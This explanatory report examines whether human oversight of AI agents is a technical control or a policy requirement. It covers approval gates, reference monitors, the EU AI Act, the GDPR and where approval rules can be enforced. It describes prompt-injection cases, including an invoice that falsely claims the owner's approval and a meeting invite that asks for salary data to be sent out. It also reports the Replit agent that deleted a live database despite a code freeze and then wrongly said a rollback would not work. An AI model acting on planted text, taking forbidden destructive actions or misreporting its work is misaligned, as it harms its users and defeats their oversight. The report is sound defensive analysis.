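# Human oversight of AI: technical security control or policy requirement?

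## What is human oversight, and when does it count as a security control?

Human oversight of AI is the practice of having people monitor an AI system and giving them the means to correct, refuse or stop what it does. Laws require it, most prominently Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, companies include it in their internal policies, and cybersecurity agencies now recommend it. In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and five partner agencies published joint guidance on AI systems that act on their own. In announcing the guidance, CISA (2026) listed "robust oversight mechanisms" alongside layered defences and strong identity management. Engineers can build identity management and auditors can test it, but human oversight is harder to classify because the phrase covers both a mechanism that holds an action until a person approves it and a line in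 a staff handbook telling people to check.

The handbook line is a policy requirement, a duty imposed by a law, a contract or an internal rule, which people must follow but can break. The machine is a technical control, a hardware or software mechanism that prevents, detects or limits an action regardless of what anyone intends. Either can exist without the other. A manager who reads the bank statement every Friday exercises human oversight with no technical control. A program that blocks every payment above a fixed sum is a technical control, but no person oversees the payments. Such a program is an automated check, which allows or blocks an action in place of a person. Today the check is often another AI model.

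Definitions of human oversight describe something people do. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, requires at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add that the activity must be deliberate, so an organisation has to assign people to it and train them. They measure its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. In their definition, technology "may" support the work, so a technical mechanism is optional. An organisation can therefore truthfully report that it has human oversight even if nothing in its software would stop an action.

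### A 5,000 dollar payment

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools such as email, a command line or a payment service. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes an agent as differing from a chatbot by working in a loop. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs human input. The harness is the software that passes the model's requests to the tools and shows permission prompts to the user. Anthropic's explainer counts the model's written instructions as part of the harness, while an Anthropic engineering article includes only the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. The narrower sense is more useful for security because instructions and code restrain an agent in very different ways.

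Suppose that the owner of a small company lets an agent handle the invoices. The agent reads the inbox, finds a bill for 5,000 dollars and is about to pay it through the company's bank. The owner wants no payment of that size to go out without the owner's approval, and there are at least four ways to require this:

- The company can adopt a staff rule under which the employee who runs the agent must ask the owner first.
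- Someone can write an instruction to the model, telling it never to send a large payment without confirmation.
- The harness can intercept the payment request and show a prompt with buttons to allow or deny it. Anthropic's products offer settings of this kind, in which a user marks each type of action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked.
- The bank can hold the payment until it receives a digital signature from the owner's phone.

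The harness prompt and the bank's hold are both approval gates, points where an action waits for approval. The bank is the service, the system that carries out the action and can refuse it. The phone is a trusted entity, the term *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) uses for a device or party outside the agent's reach that carries the person's approval to the service.

All four arrangements look equivalent when everyone behaves as intended, but they differ under prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants text in material the agent reads to make it follow their instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the joint guidance that CISA announced, gives the example of phishing emails that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Our invoice could carry a line stating that the owner has already approved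 it and that the agent should pay at once. The model may then follow the planted line instead of its original instruction, because it receives both as text. The bank would still require a signature, whatever the invoice contained.

In each arrangement the owner is a human "in the loop", someone who approves each action before it happens. A human "on the loop" watches the agent work and can step in. The owner would be on the loop if the agent paid bills freely while the owner watched a live list of transfers with a cancel button. This would protect the 5,000 dollars only if the bank left enough time between the order and the transfer for a person to notice. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency accepts either model for autonomous agents, and separately suggests a process for human intervention where actions are irreversible or high-risk. The terms are used loosely. The Australian Signals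 Directorate (2026), commenting on an incident in August, recommended a human in the loop to "review, approve and monitor" agents, which combines the two roles. The term "in the loop" also doesn't specify how much one approval covers. In Anthropic's Plan Mode the user approves a whole plan before the agent starts, so an owner might approve forty invoices with one click.

### Rules, machinery and locks

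Security professionals commonly sort controls by what they consist of. Administrative controls are rules, procedures, training and contracts. Technical controls are hardware and software, and physical controls are things like doors, guards and safes. Even the staff rule is therefore an administrative control, and human oversight nearly always counts as a security control in this broad sense. But buyers and regulators usually want to know only whether the approval requirement would still work if an agent or employee did not comply with it.

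The signature at the bank is technical with a physical element. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that an agent cannot physically handle devices, so a button that a finger must press adds protection that a button on the agent's own screen does not. The instruction to the model is harder to classify because it is in software but works like a staff rule, stating what should happen and relying on compliance. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and governing business agents, makes the same distinction by letting the model propose an action while code outside the model authorises and executes it. The method requires approval gates to hold even if the model follows instructions hidden in a document, and it forbids the agent from getting around a refusal by trying another tool.

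A second division, by timing, separates preventive controls, which stop an unwanted event, from detective controls, which reveal it. The bank's hold is preventive, while an alert about an unusual transfer or a monthly reconciliation of accounts is detective. One mechanism can do both. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, the control point allows a proposed action, refuses it or halts for human approval, and it records every proposal and decision so that a reviewer can later reconstruct what the agent attempted. Detection is most useful when someone can still undo the damage. A bank may be able to recall a mistaken transfer to a known supplier, but it is less likely to recover a payment to a thief who has already emptied the account.

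### Three tests for an enforcement mechanism

The reference monitor has been a standard for judging preventive mechanisms in computer security since the 1970s. It is an idealised gatekeeper that decides, for instance, whether a program may open a file. The US government's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, requires it to be "tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to be subject to analysis and testing". The standard is demanding, and the catalogue leaves this control out of its low, moderate and high baselines, the sets of controls it recommends by default.

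For the payment, "always invoked" means that money can leave the account only through the gate. A gate on the bank's payment interface fails this test if the agent can also log in to the bank's website or has a company card number. "Tamperproof" means that the agent cannot change the gate's code or settings, including the threshold above which it applies and the record of which phone belongs to the owner. The last test is simplicity. An expert can completely examine a short program that checks whether a valid signature matches a payment, but nobody can examine a large language model that way, which is one reason to be wary of an automated check that uses a second model to judge the first.

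*Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) restates the tests for AI agents that handle money. A conventional reference monitor often decides whether a user or program may access an object, but here it decides whether one specific machine-generated request may receive a temporary authorisation. That authorisation must be valid only for that exact action, a requirement called effect binding. Without it, the owner's signature for a 5,000-dollar payment to a supplier might release the money to somebody else.

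Research systems have done little about the third test. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems for agents, found that 11 of them formalised their policies to some degree, but none verified the code enforcing those policies. All but one also assumed that the agent and its provider were benign. The enforcement code may still be sound, but confidence in it rests on ordinary testing. The review makes a fair case for going beyond that, since enforcement code is a small part of any agent.

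Passing all three tests would not settle which policy the control should enforce. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) points out that a reference monitor enforces whatever policy it is given, and that the concept does not determine which approvals an AI-generated transaction should need. For example, a flawless gate with a 10,000-dollar threshold will let our payment through.

### Control before the act, oversight after it

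The distinction between preventing and detecting failures also appears in the debate about what laws mean by "oversight". In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed how writers on management and on AI use "control" and "oversight", and proposed a clearer separation. They define control as operational, acting before or during an event to prevent failure. Oversight either reviews events afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it works through detection, repair and incentives to do better next time. They use "supervision" for the two together.

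By these definitions, the signature at the bank is control. The owner's monthly review of the statements is oversight, and so is the decision to require approval for payments above a certain sum. Manheim and Homewood also recognise active oversight, in which a person monitors a running system and intervenes, and they count adversarial testing before release as oversight too, so timing alone doesn't separate oversight from control. They insist that oversight can prevent a failure only by calling on a control. An owner who spots the bad payment in time but has no means of stopping it cannot prevent the loss.

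They criticize legal and policy texts for using "oversight" and "control" without distinguishing them, and name the EU AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, and the OECD's AI principles. In their reading, the EU act assumes that human oversight works, offers no evidence for this, and leaves standards bodies to define what would make oversight meaningful. The terms are also confused outside AI. They cite a 2017 study of company boards, which found definitions that used control, monitoring and oversight interchangeably. If a rule requires "human oversight" without defining it, one company could install the gate at the bank, another could schedule a quarterly review of payments, and both could claim to comply.

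The distinction between oversight and control is not always clear, as Manheim and Homewood acknowledge. In their example, a human inspector at the end of a factory line is overseeing production if the inspector is outside the system, but controlling its output if the inspector is part of the system. A bank's fraud team is ambiguous in the same way. Manheim and Homewood recommend that management choose a description, document it, and state which risk the arrangement addresses and how it could fail. That seems right, and this documentation matters more than the label, since people will probably keep calling the owner's approval "human oversight" in ordinary and legal usage, even though they would classify it as control. Manheim and Homewood also warn that a person whose job is to confirm a computation the system has already made may add only the appearance of human judgment to an automated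 process.

### What the person needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that overseers are effective if and only if they have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, are in command of their own conduct, and have intentions that fit the role. In their view, meeting the first three conditions makes a person morally responsible for the outcome, and the fourth means that the person also wants to do the job properly. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. The EDPS adopted a version of the list in its 2025 paper.

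Technical mechanisms are best at giving the overseer power over the outcome, which Sterz and colleagues call causal power. If a bank will not pay without the owner's signature, the owner can stop a payment by refusing to sign. Sterz and colleagues contrast causal power with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. An organisation can also take away the power that its software grants. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

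Software can supply some of the knowledge the owner needs. The owner's phone can show the payee, amount and account number on a trusted display, which gets its description of the action from software the agent cannot influence. The owner can then see that the money is going to an unfamiliar account. The display can establish that the company ordered the goods, or that the price is reasonable, only if someone has recorded those facts where the software can find them. Otherwise, the owner has to know the business well enough to judge.

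Self-control means being able to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which takes attention as well as freedom. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person whose mind wanders during the dull job of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles. The EDPS cites a March 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television show. Sterz and colleagues also made a table of factors that help or hinder overseers. In it, they linked technical design only to power and knowledge, and linked self-control and intentions to factors such as training, motivation, exhaustion and job design. They present these factors as examples that still need empirical research, and the table may slightly understate what engineering can do. US accident investigators also faulted Uber's design for doing too little to detect and counter the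 driver's distraction, which implies that better equipment could have helped. Similarly, a payment gate could refuse approvals that arrive within two seconds of the request, though it could not make the owner use the extra time to think.

Technical controls can do least to ensure that overseers have fitting intentions. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported. Staff were formally responsible for checking the resulting debt notices and had the authority and understanding to override them. But management rewarded volume, and many employees processed the notices without proper review. Similarly, if our company delegates its approvals to a clerk whose bonus depends on clearing invoices quickly, the clerk's signature will be cryptographically valid but worth very little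 as a check. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) therefore advises supporting oversight with organisational practices and training as well as technical safeguards.

Technical mechanisms can still influence people's intentions indirectly, by making it harder for them to deny having approved something. Breckenridge and colleagues define a strong form of their protocol that holds even when the human tries to delegate approval to the agent. They argue that if an approval requires a physical press on a separate device, a person can hardly claim afterwards that the agent gave it without their noticing. Whether this makes people more careful depends on what they expect to be held accountable for. Sterz and colleagues think that a sense of accountability can make overseers more attentive, but they warn that overseers who must file a report after every override may stop overriding. For example,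 if a company requires a written explanation for refusing an invoice but not for approving one, its approver has a reason to approve the 5,000-dollar payment.

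## What do laws require when they require human oversight?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies only to systems the act classes as high-risk. These include AI used in hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, as well as AI that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices. An agent that pays invoices is probably not high-risk, so Article 14 would not require our company to have anyone approve the 5,000-dollar payment. If the company also used an AI system to rank applicants for a bookkeeping job, that system would be high-risk, and oversight duties would fall on both the software's maker (the "provider") and our company (the "deployer"). The act exempts military systems, which have their own directives. The cybersecurity agencies' guidance on agents is only advisory.

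### The five paragraphs of Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* begins by requiring providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. It does not define "effectively" or set a level of performance, such as the share of errors that a reviewer should catch. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether they arise from the intended use or from misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee. The paragraph puts particular weight on risks that remain after the provider has met the act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. A vendor therefore can't excuse a badly built ranking by arguing that a recruiter should have corrected it.

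Paragraph 3 distinguishes between technical controls and policy requirements in the act's own terms. The provider can build measures into the system before sale, "when technically feasible", or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. In the hiring tool, a built-in measure might be software that sends no rejection until a recruiter has opened the application. A deployer measure might be an instruction in the manual to reread every tenth rejected application. The provider can use either kind or both, in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

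Read literally, this lets a provider meet the duty through the manual alone if the risk is low enough. One could argue that "when technically feasible" obliges providers to build in whatever they can, but the sentence does not clearly say so. Recital 73, part of the act's explanatory preamble, goes further, stating that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". This is close to the tamperproof test for a reference monitor, but recitals only guide the interpretation of a law and create no duties on their own.

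Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do. The provider has to supply the system in a way that enables them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
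- intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state, through a stop button or something similar.

An engineer can test the last two by overriding a ranking and checking that the override persists, or by pressing the stop button and timing the halt. The provider still has to define a safe state. Stopping a ranking tool harms nobody, but if an agent is stopped halfway through forty payments, the provider needs a rule for which ones to complete. Software can encourage awareness of automation bias but can't ensure it, because it is a state of mind.

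None of the five abilities amounts to an approval gate. The overseer must be able to override an output, but paragraph 4 does not require anyone to look at it before it takes effect. If the hiring tool sent rejections overnight and a recruiter could reverse them in the morning, the provider could argue that it had met the requirement, since reversal is one of the listed options. (Data protection law would be a bigger obstacle, as described below.)

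Paragraph 5 does require approval in advance for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, in which software recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Software could enforce part of this by withholding the match until two different accounts have confirmed it, but it would be harder to establish that the second person examined the images before agreeing with the first. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, where one person checks another's decision, from parallel review, where neither knows what the other decided, and notes that parallel review reduces the influence of the first judgment. The word "separately" fits parallel review better. But recital 73 suggests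 that it could be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications automatically, which would not prove that the two judgments were independent.

Paragraph 5 has a wide exception. Its two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Authorities in these fields have strong reasons to identify people from footage. Article 26 still gives people some protection by forbidding police to make a decision with adverse legal effects on them based solely on a search of recorded footage.

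### What the deployer owes

Article 14 mostly concerns the product, while the European Commission's *Article 26* concerns the organisation using it. Deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Competence and training leave records that an inspector can read. Authority is harder to verify because an organisation can grant it formally but discourage its use, as managers in the Polish employment offices did. If our company's recruiter can reorder the ranking on screen but has to justify each change to an impatient manager, an inspector would learn more from interviewing the recruiter than from reading the job description.

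Article 26 also obliges deployers to take technical and organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions for use. This makes the measures that a provider leaves to the deployer under Article 14(3) legally binding. If the instructions require our company to reread every tenth rejection, skipping the task could breach the act, even though the software would work without it. The deployer can still decide how to organise its staff and resources to carry out these measures.

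The remaining duties support oversight after the fact. Deployers must monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and report serious incidents. They must also keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. Financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that financial law already sets for them, so a bank and our company could meet the same duty in quite different ways. Authorities can fine a deployer that breaches Article 26 up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

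### When the duties begin, and the missing standard

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to its preamble, the burden on companies was heavier than expected because technical standards and national authorities' preparations were late. The amended *Article 113* sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include the hiring tool, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

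Many systems will remain exempt from the duties for longer. According to the law firm Cooley, a provider that has lawfully put one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without new obligations unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Most of the high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, which the EU has moved to separate machinery legislation. The regulation also softened the act's general duty on AI literacy, so providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient. The duty in Article 26 to assign trained overseers is separate and more specific.

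The delay matters for oversight because a European standard is supposed to turn the general wording of Article 14 into requirements that a provider can follow. Providers that conform to a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal, are legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the requested standards, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

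The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is among the unfinished ones. The German standards body published its edition of the draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August, and DIN took public comments on it until 7 October 2026. Its table of contents follows Article 14 closely, with separate headings for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving to a safe state. Other headings cover problems that the article leaves open:

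- how much time a person has to react, and what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible;
- overload of the overseers, and testing for automation bias;
- the conditions under which a provider may leave measures to the deployer, and limits on the risk that may then remain.

The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has no separate category for approval before an action. But the biometric part has a heading on the "technical prevention" of unreviewed identifications, which suggests that the drafters want software to enforce the two-person rule. Part 1 of the same series, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is a draft on logging that covers recording who reviewed an identification.

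The final version could come fairly quickly. In October 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC decided that a key AI standard could skip its second, formal vote if the vote at the public enquiry was positive, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). This speed has a drawback, because the standard will largely settle what "effectively" means in practice, and standards committees are less open to the public than parliaments. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised the issue of openness with the Commission, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). In the meantime, providers can use national guidance such as the *Human oversight guideline* that Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, issued in December 2025, but following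 it does not give them the presumption of compliance.

### When does a decision count as a human one?

Data protection law has dealt with a related question for longer. In the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations working out how oversight fits into their governance look to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, for guidance. Unlike Article 14, the GDPR already applies and is not limited to high-risk AI.

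Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rejecting a job applicant would normally have such an effect, while paying a supplier's invoice normally would not. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

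A human can therefore take part before the decision, which can remove it from the scope of Article 22, or respond to a complaint, as a safeguard for a decision the machine has already made. The first possibility creates a temptation to add a person who clicks "confirm" and changes nothing. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this in their guidelines on automated decisions, which require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

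The EU Court of Justice addressed a subtler version of the problem on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, which estimated the probability that she would repay. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it gave only general information, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores.

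The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the lender would not know how the score was produced and the agency, which did know, would have no duties under Article 22. Whether Article 22 applied therefore depended on how much the loan officer relied on the score, not just on whether an officer was involved.

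The judgment sets no threshold for "draws strongly", and it concerned credit scores, so whether it applies to other rankings is debatable. But its reasoning could extend to our hiring tool. If the recruiter always interviews the five highest-ranked applicants and never opens the other files, the ranking has arguably decided who is rejected. Reviewing the software would not reveal this, because whether the ranking is advisory or decisive depends on how each company uses it.

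The UK wrote a version of the test into statute with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can also specify by regulation which arrangements count as meaningful human involvement. The act is also more permissive than EU law because it restricts solely automated decisions mainly where they use sensitive data, such as health records. It allows other solely automated decisions with safeguards that include human intervention on request.

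The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already described what it expects of a reviewer in its guidance on AI and data protection, updated in 2023 under the older law. A reviewer should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. Someone who routinely applies the recommendation does not qualify. An employer could write all of this into a job description before anyone has reviewed a decision, so evidence of practice, such as how often reviewers disagree with the system and on what grounds, is worth more than the description.

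EU law in this area may also change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package that included amendments to the AI Act and the GDPR. The GDPR changes were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Why adding a person may not improve the decision

These laws assume that a suitably placed person will improve decisions. The EDPS examined that assumption in its 2025 paper, which compares common beliefs about oversight with cases in which they failed, but does not interpret the law. The EDPS argues that simply adding a person does not ensure better outcomes and can make flawed systems appear to be under human control.

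The paper gives evidence against the belief that a decision stays human when a machine makes the suggestion. It cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. The paper also describes an English police force that used an algorithm to rate the risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say but frequently followed the rating. The EDPS recommends that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, organisations presume that the system operates automatically and design oversight accordingly. This is close to the reasoning in SCHUFA, applied inside one organisation.

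Article 14 requires that overseers can interpret the output, and explanations are the usual means. But in an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations that came with easily understood explanations reduced the accuracy of their choices. The EDPS interprets this to mean that such explanations may encourage people to trust a recommendation they ought to question. It also cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when tasks were difficult, so a provider can't assume either effect without testing the explanation on its users.

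Reviewers may also follow their employer's interests. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, ran field experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that design. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests above fairness. Article 26 may not prevent this, because all of them could have met its requirements for competence, training and authority.

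In other cases, overseers lacked the authority, time or understanding to intervene. In 2020, England's exams regulator used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. IBM relied on doctors to catch unsafe suggestions from Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, but many doctors had neither the time nor the understanding of the system to do so.

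The EDPS chose these cases to illustrate its points, so they show how oversight can fail but not how often it does. Most of them also lack a comparison with the same system running without a reviewer. They do establish that an organisation can satisfy the visible parts of a legal duty, with a named reviewer and a working override, and still get no protection from it. Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, has made a similar but broader criticism of oversight policies.

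### Which duties can anyone test?

The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible methods ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists but can't show that an overseer would recognise when to press it.

The table below sorts the main duties by the kind of evidence that could show compliance. A test of the machine examines the software's behaviour, and an inspection of the organisation examines its records, staffing and practices. "Neither" means that the duty could be unmet even if both checks had good results.

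| Duty | What could show compliance | Reason or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Measures built into the system (AI Act, Article 14(3)(a)) | Test of the machine | Shows that the measures work, not that the provider chose the right ones |
| Override, reversal and stop (Article 14(4)(d) and (e)) | Test of the machine | A tester can operate each function |
| Measures left to the deployer (Articles 14(3)(b) and 26(1)) | Inspection of the organisation | The software may run the same way without them |
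| Understanding and correct interpretation (Article 14(4)(a) and (c)) | Neither | Manuals and training records show only an opportunity to learn |
| Awareness of automation bias (Article 14(4)(b)) | Neither | A warning on the screen does not prove awareness |
| Two confirmations of a biometric match (Article 14(5)) | Test of the machine | Software can withhold the match until both arrive |
| Separate verification by those two people (Article 14(5)) | Neither | The second person may simply agree with the first |
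| Competent, trained overseers with authority and support (Article 26(2)) | Inspection of the organisation | Interviews are needed to see whether staff can use their authority |
| Keeping logs for six months (Article 26(6)) | Inspection of the organisation | A machine test can show that logging works, but not that the company keeps the logs |
| Human intervention on request (GDPR, Article 22(3)) | Inspection of the organisation | Complaint files show who responded and what changed |
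| Whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score (SCHUFA) | Inspection of the organisation | Loan records show how often lenders depart from the score |
| "Meaningful human involvement" (UK act of 2025) | Neither | Time spent and disagreement rates are only indirect evidence |
| "Effective" oversight (AI Act, Article 14(1)) | Neither | The act sets no measure of effectiveness |

The duties in the "neither" rows can be tested, but only by testing people and machine together. The rate at which people disagree with the tool can mislead on its own. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. As the EDPS notes, this may reflect justified trust in the tool or a lack of independent judgment. To tell which, testers need cases in which the tool is known to be wrong.

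Airport security produces such cases with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons or other threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells screeners which ones they caught and missed. An employer could similarly plant a few obviously misranked applications among the real ones and count how many its recruiter corrected. The result would depend on how hard the planted errors were to spot, so companies would need a common method to compare scores. The EDPS has called for standardised metrics of this kind, and the European draft's heading on testing for automation bias suggests that at least one such metric might reach the final standard.

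## Where can a rule that a human must approve be enforced?

Article 14 lets a provider choose between building an oversight measure into a system and writing it into the manual. An owner who wants to approve an agent's payments has more options and can put the rule in at least five places: a written procedure, an instruction to the model, the harness, the agent's credentials, or the service that carries out the payment. A credential is whatever the agent presents to gain access, such as a password or a digital key, and its permissions determine what the holder may do. The five places differ in how an agent could get past the rule and in who could switch it off.

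### Five places for one rule

The written procedure is the easiest to adopt, but it is also the easiest to skip because it works only when an employee remembers it, and the agent may never have received it. An instruction to the model reaches the agent each time it runs, but the model still decides whether a given payment falls under the instruction, and prompt injection can change that decision. *General controls*, guidance from OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software flaws, recommends putting approval checkpoints in the infrastructure around the model. The agent should be "technically incapable of proceeding without a verified human approval signal".

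Instructions still reduce the number of bad attempts. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. In their view, defences that work on a model's text lower the odds that it obeys an attacker. They argue that a failure rate of a few percent may be acceptable for text quality but not for irreversible actions, because the attacker can try again. If an instruction planted in a fake invoice worked 3% of the time and each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent fifty invoices would have a 78% chance of getting at least one payment.

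In the harness, ordinary code takes over the decision. It can stop every call to the payment tool and wait for a click, whatever the model has concluded. But it sees only the calls that pass through it, and an agent that can edit files might be able to change the harness's settings. The developer has discretion too. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a feature that pauses an agent before a chosen function and passes the function's name and values to the customer's application, which is supposed to put the question to a person. If a developer made the application answer yes automatically, the gate would still exist but the owner would never hear from it. (Proving that a person gave the answer is a separate problem.)

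Permissions work differently because they remove the agent's ability to act. If the agent's bank login can draft payments but not release them, a planted line can't get a payment released through that login, even if it persuades the model. A tester can confirm this by trying to release a payment. However, a permission stays granted or denied until someone changes it, so an approval rule also needs a mechanism that grants permission to release a single payment once the owner agrees. Surapani and colleagues describe a partial version of this mechanism in the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. The revision lets an agent start with narrow permissions and request more when an operation needs them.

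Permissions can also be too coarse. Surapani and colleagues found that Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform checks permissions on every call, but only against the role under which the agent runs. That role is not tied to a task or to the person who requested it. An agent whose role covers supplier payments could therefore pay the wrong supplier and pass the check.

The service that carries out an action is the last place the rule can be enforced. A bank that requires the owner's signature will refuse an unsigned payment whether the order arrives through a tool, a browser or a second agent. But the bank has little information about why the agent ordered the payment. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant asked to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a line asking for the user's salary details to be sent to an outside email address. The assistant's credentials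 are valid, so without more context the email service must either block all outside email or let this message through. A check in the program that coordinates the agent's work can trace the request back to the invitation, but it misses any call that bypasses that program. Surapani and colleagues conclude that "no single placement both sees the workflow and controls the boundary", and they recommend combining several.

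The bank's lack of context matters less for human approval than for an automated check, because the owner can supply the missing judgment if they can see what the signature covers. The table applies the three reference-monitor tests to each place where the rule can be enforced.

| Place | Always invoked? | Tamperproof? | Simple enough to examine? | Who can switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written procedure | No, only when staff remember it | No | Easy to read, but there is no mechanism to test | Management, or any employee who ignores it |
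| Instruction to the model | No, the model receives it but may not apply it | No, planted text can override it | No, its effect depends on the whole model | Whoever writes the instructions, or an attacker using prompt injection |
| Harness | Only for actions that pass through it | Only if the agent cannot reach its code or settings | Often, if the gate is a small, separate program | The user, the developer and sometimes the agent |
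| Credentials and permissions | Yes, if the agent has no other credentials | Yes, if the agent cannot grant itself permissions | Usually for one agent, less so for many overlapping roles | An administrator |
| Service | Yes, for everything that service carries out | Yes against the agent, but not against someone who controls the account | Yes for the signature check, no for the bank's systems as a whole | The service, or the customer's authorised staff |

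Even the bank can enforce human approval only for its own transactions, so before relying on the bank's check, the owner needs a list of every way the agent could spend money.

### Replit and Amazon

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language requests. According to his posts at the time, the agent deleted the application's live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly reported that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data.

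The rule in this case was an instruction to the model. The agent's permissions still let it write to the live database, so nothing else prevented the deletion when the instruction failed. Lemkin complained afterwards that users had no way to enforce a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. It would also add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change the code. Separating the databases enforces the rule through the agent's permissions, since an agent that can reach only a development database can't delete the live one.

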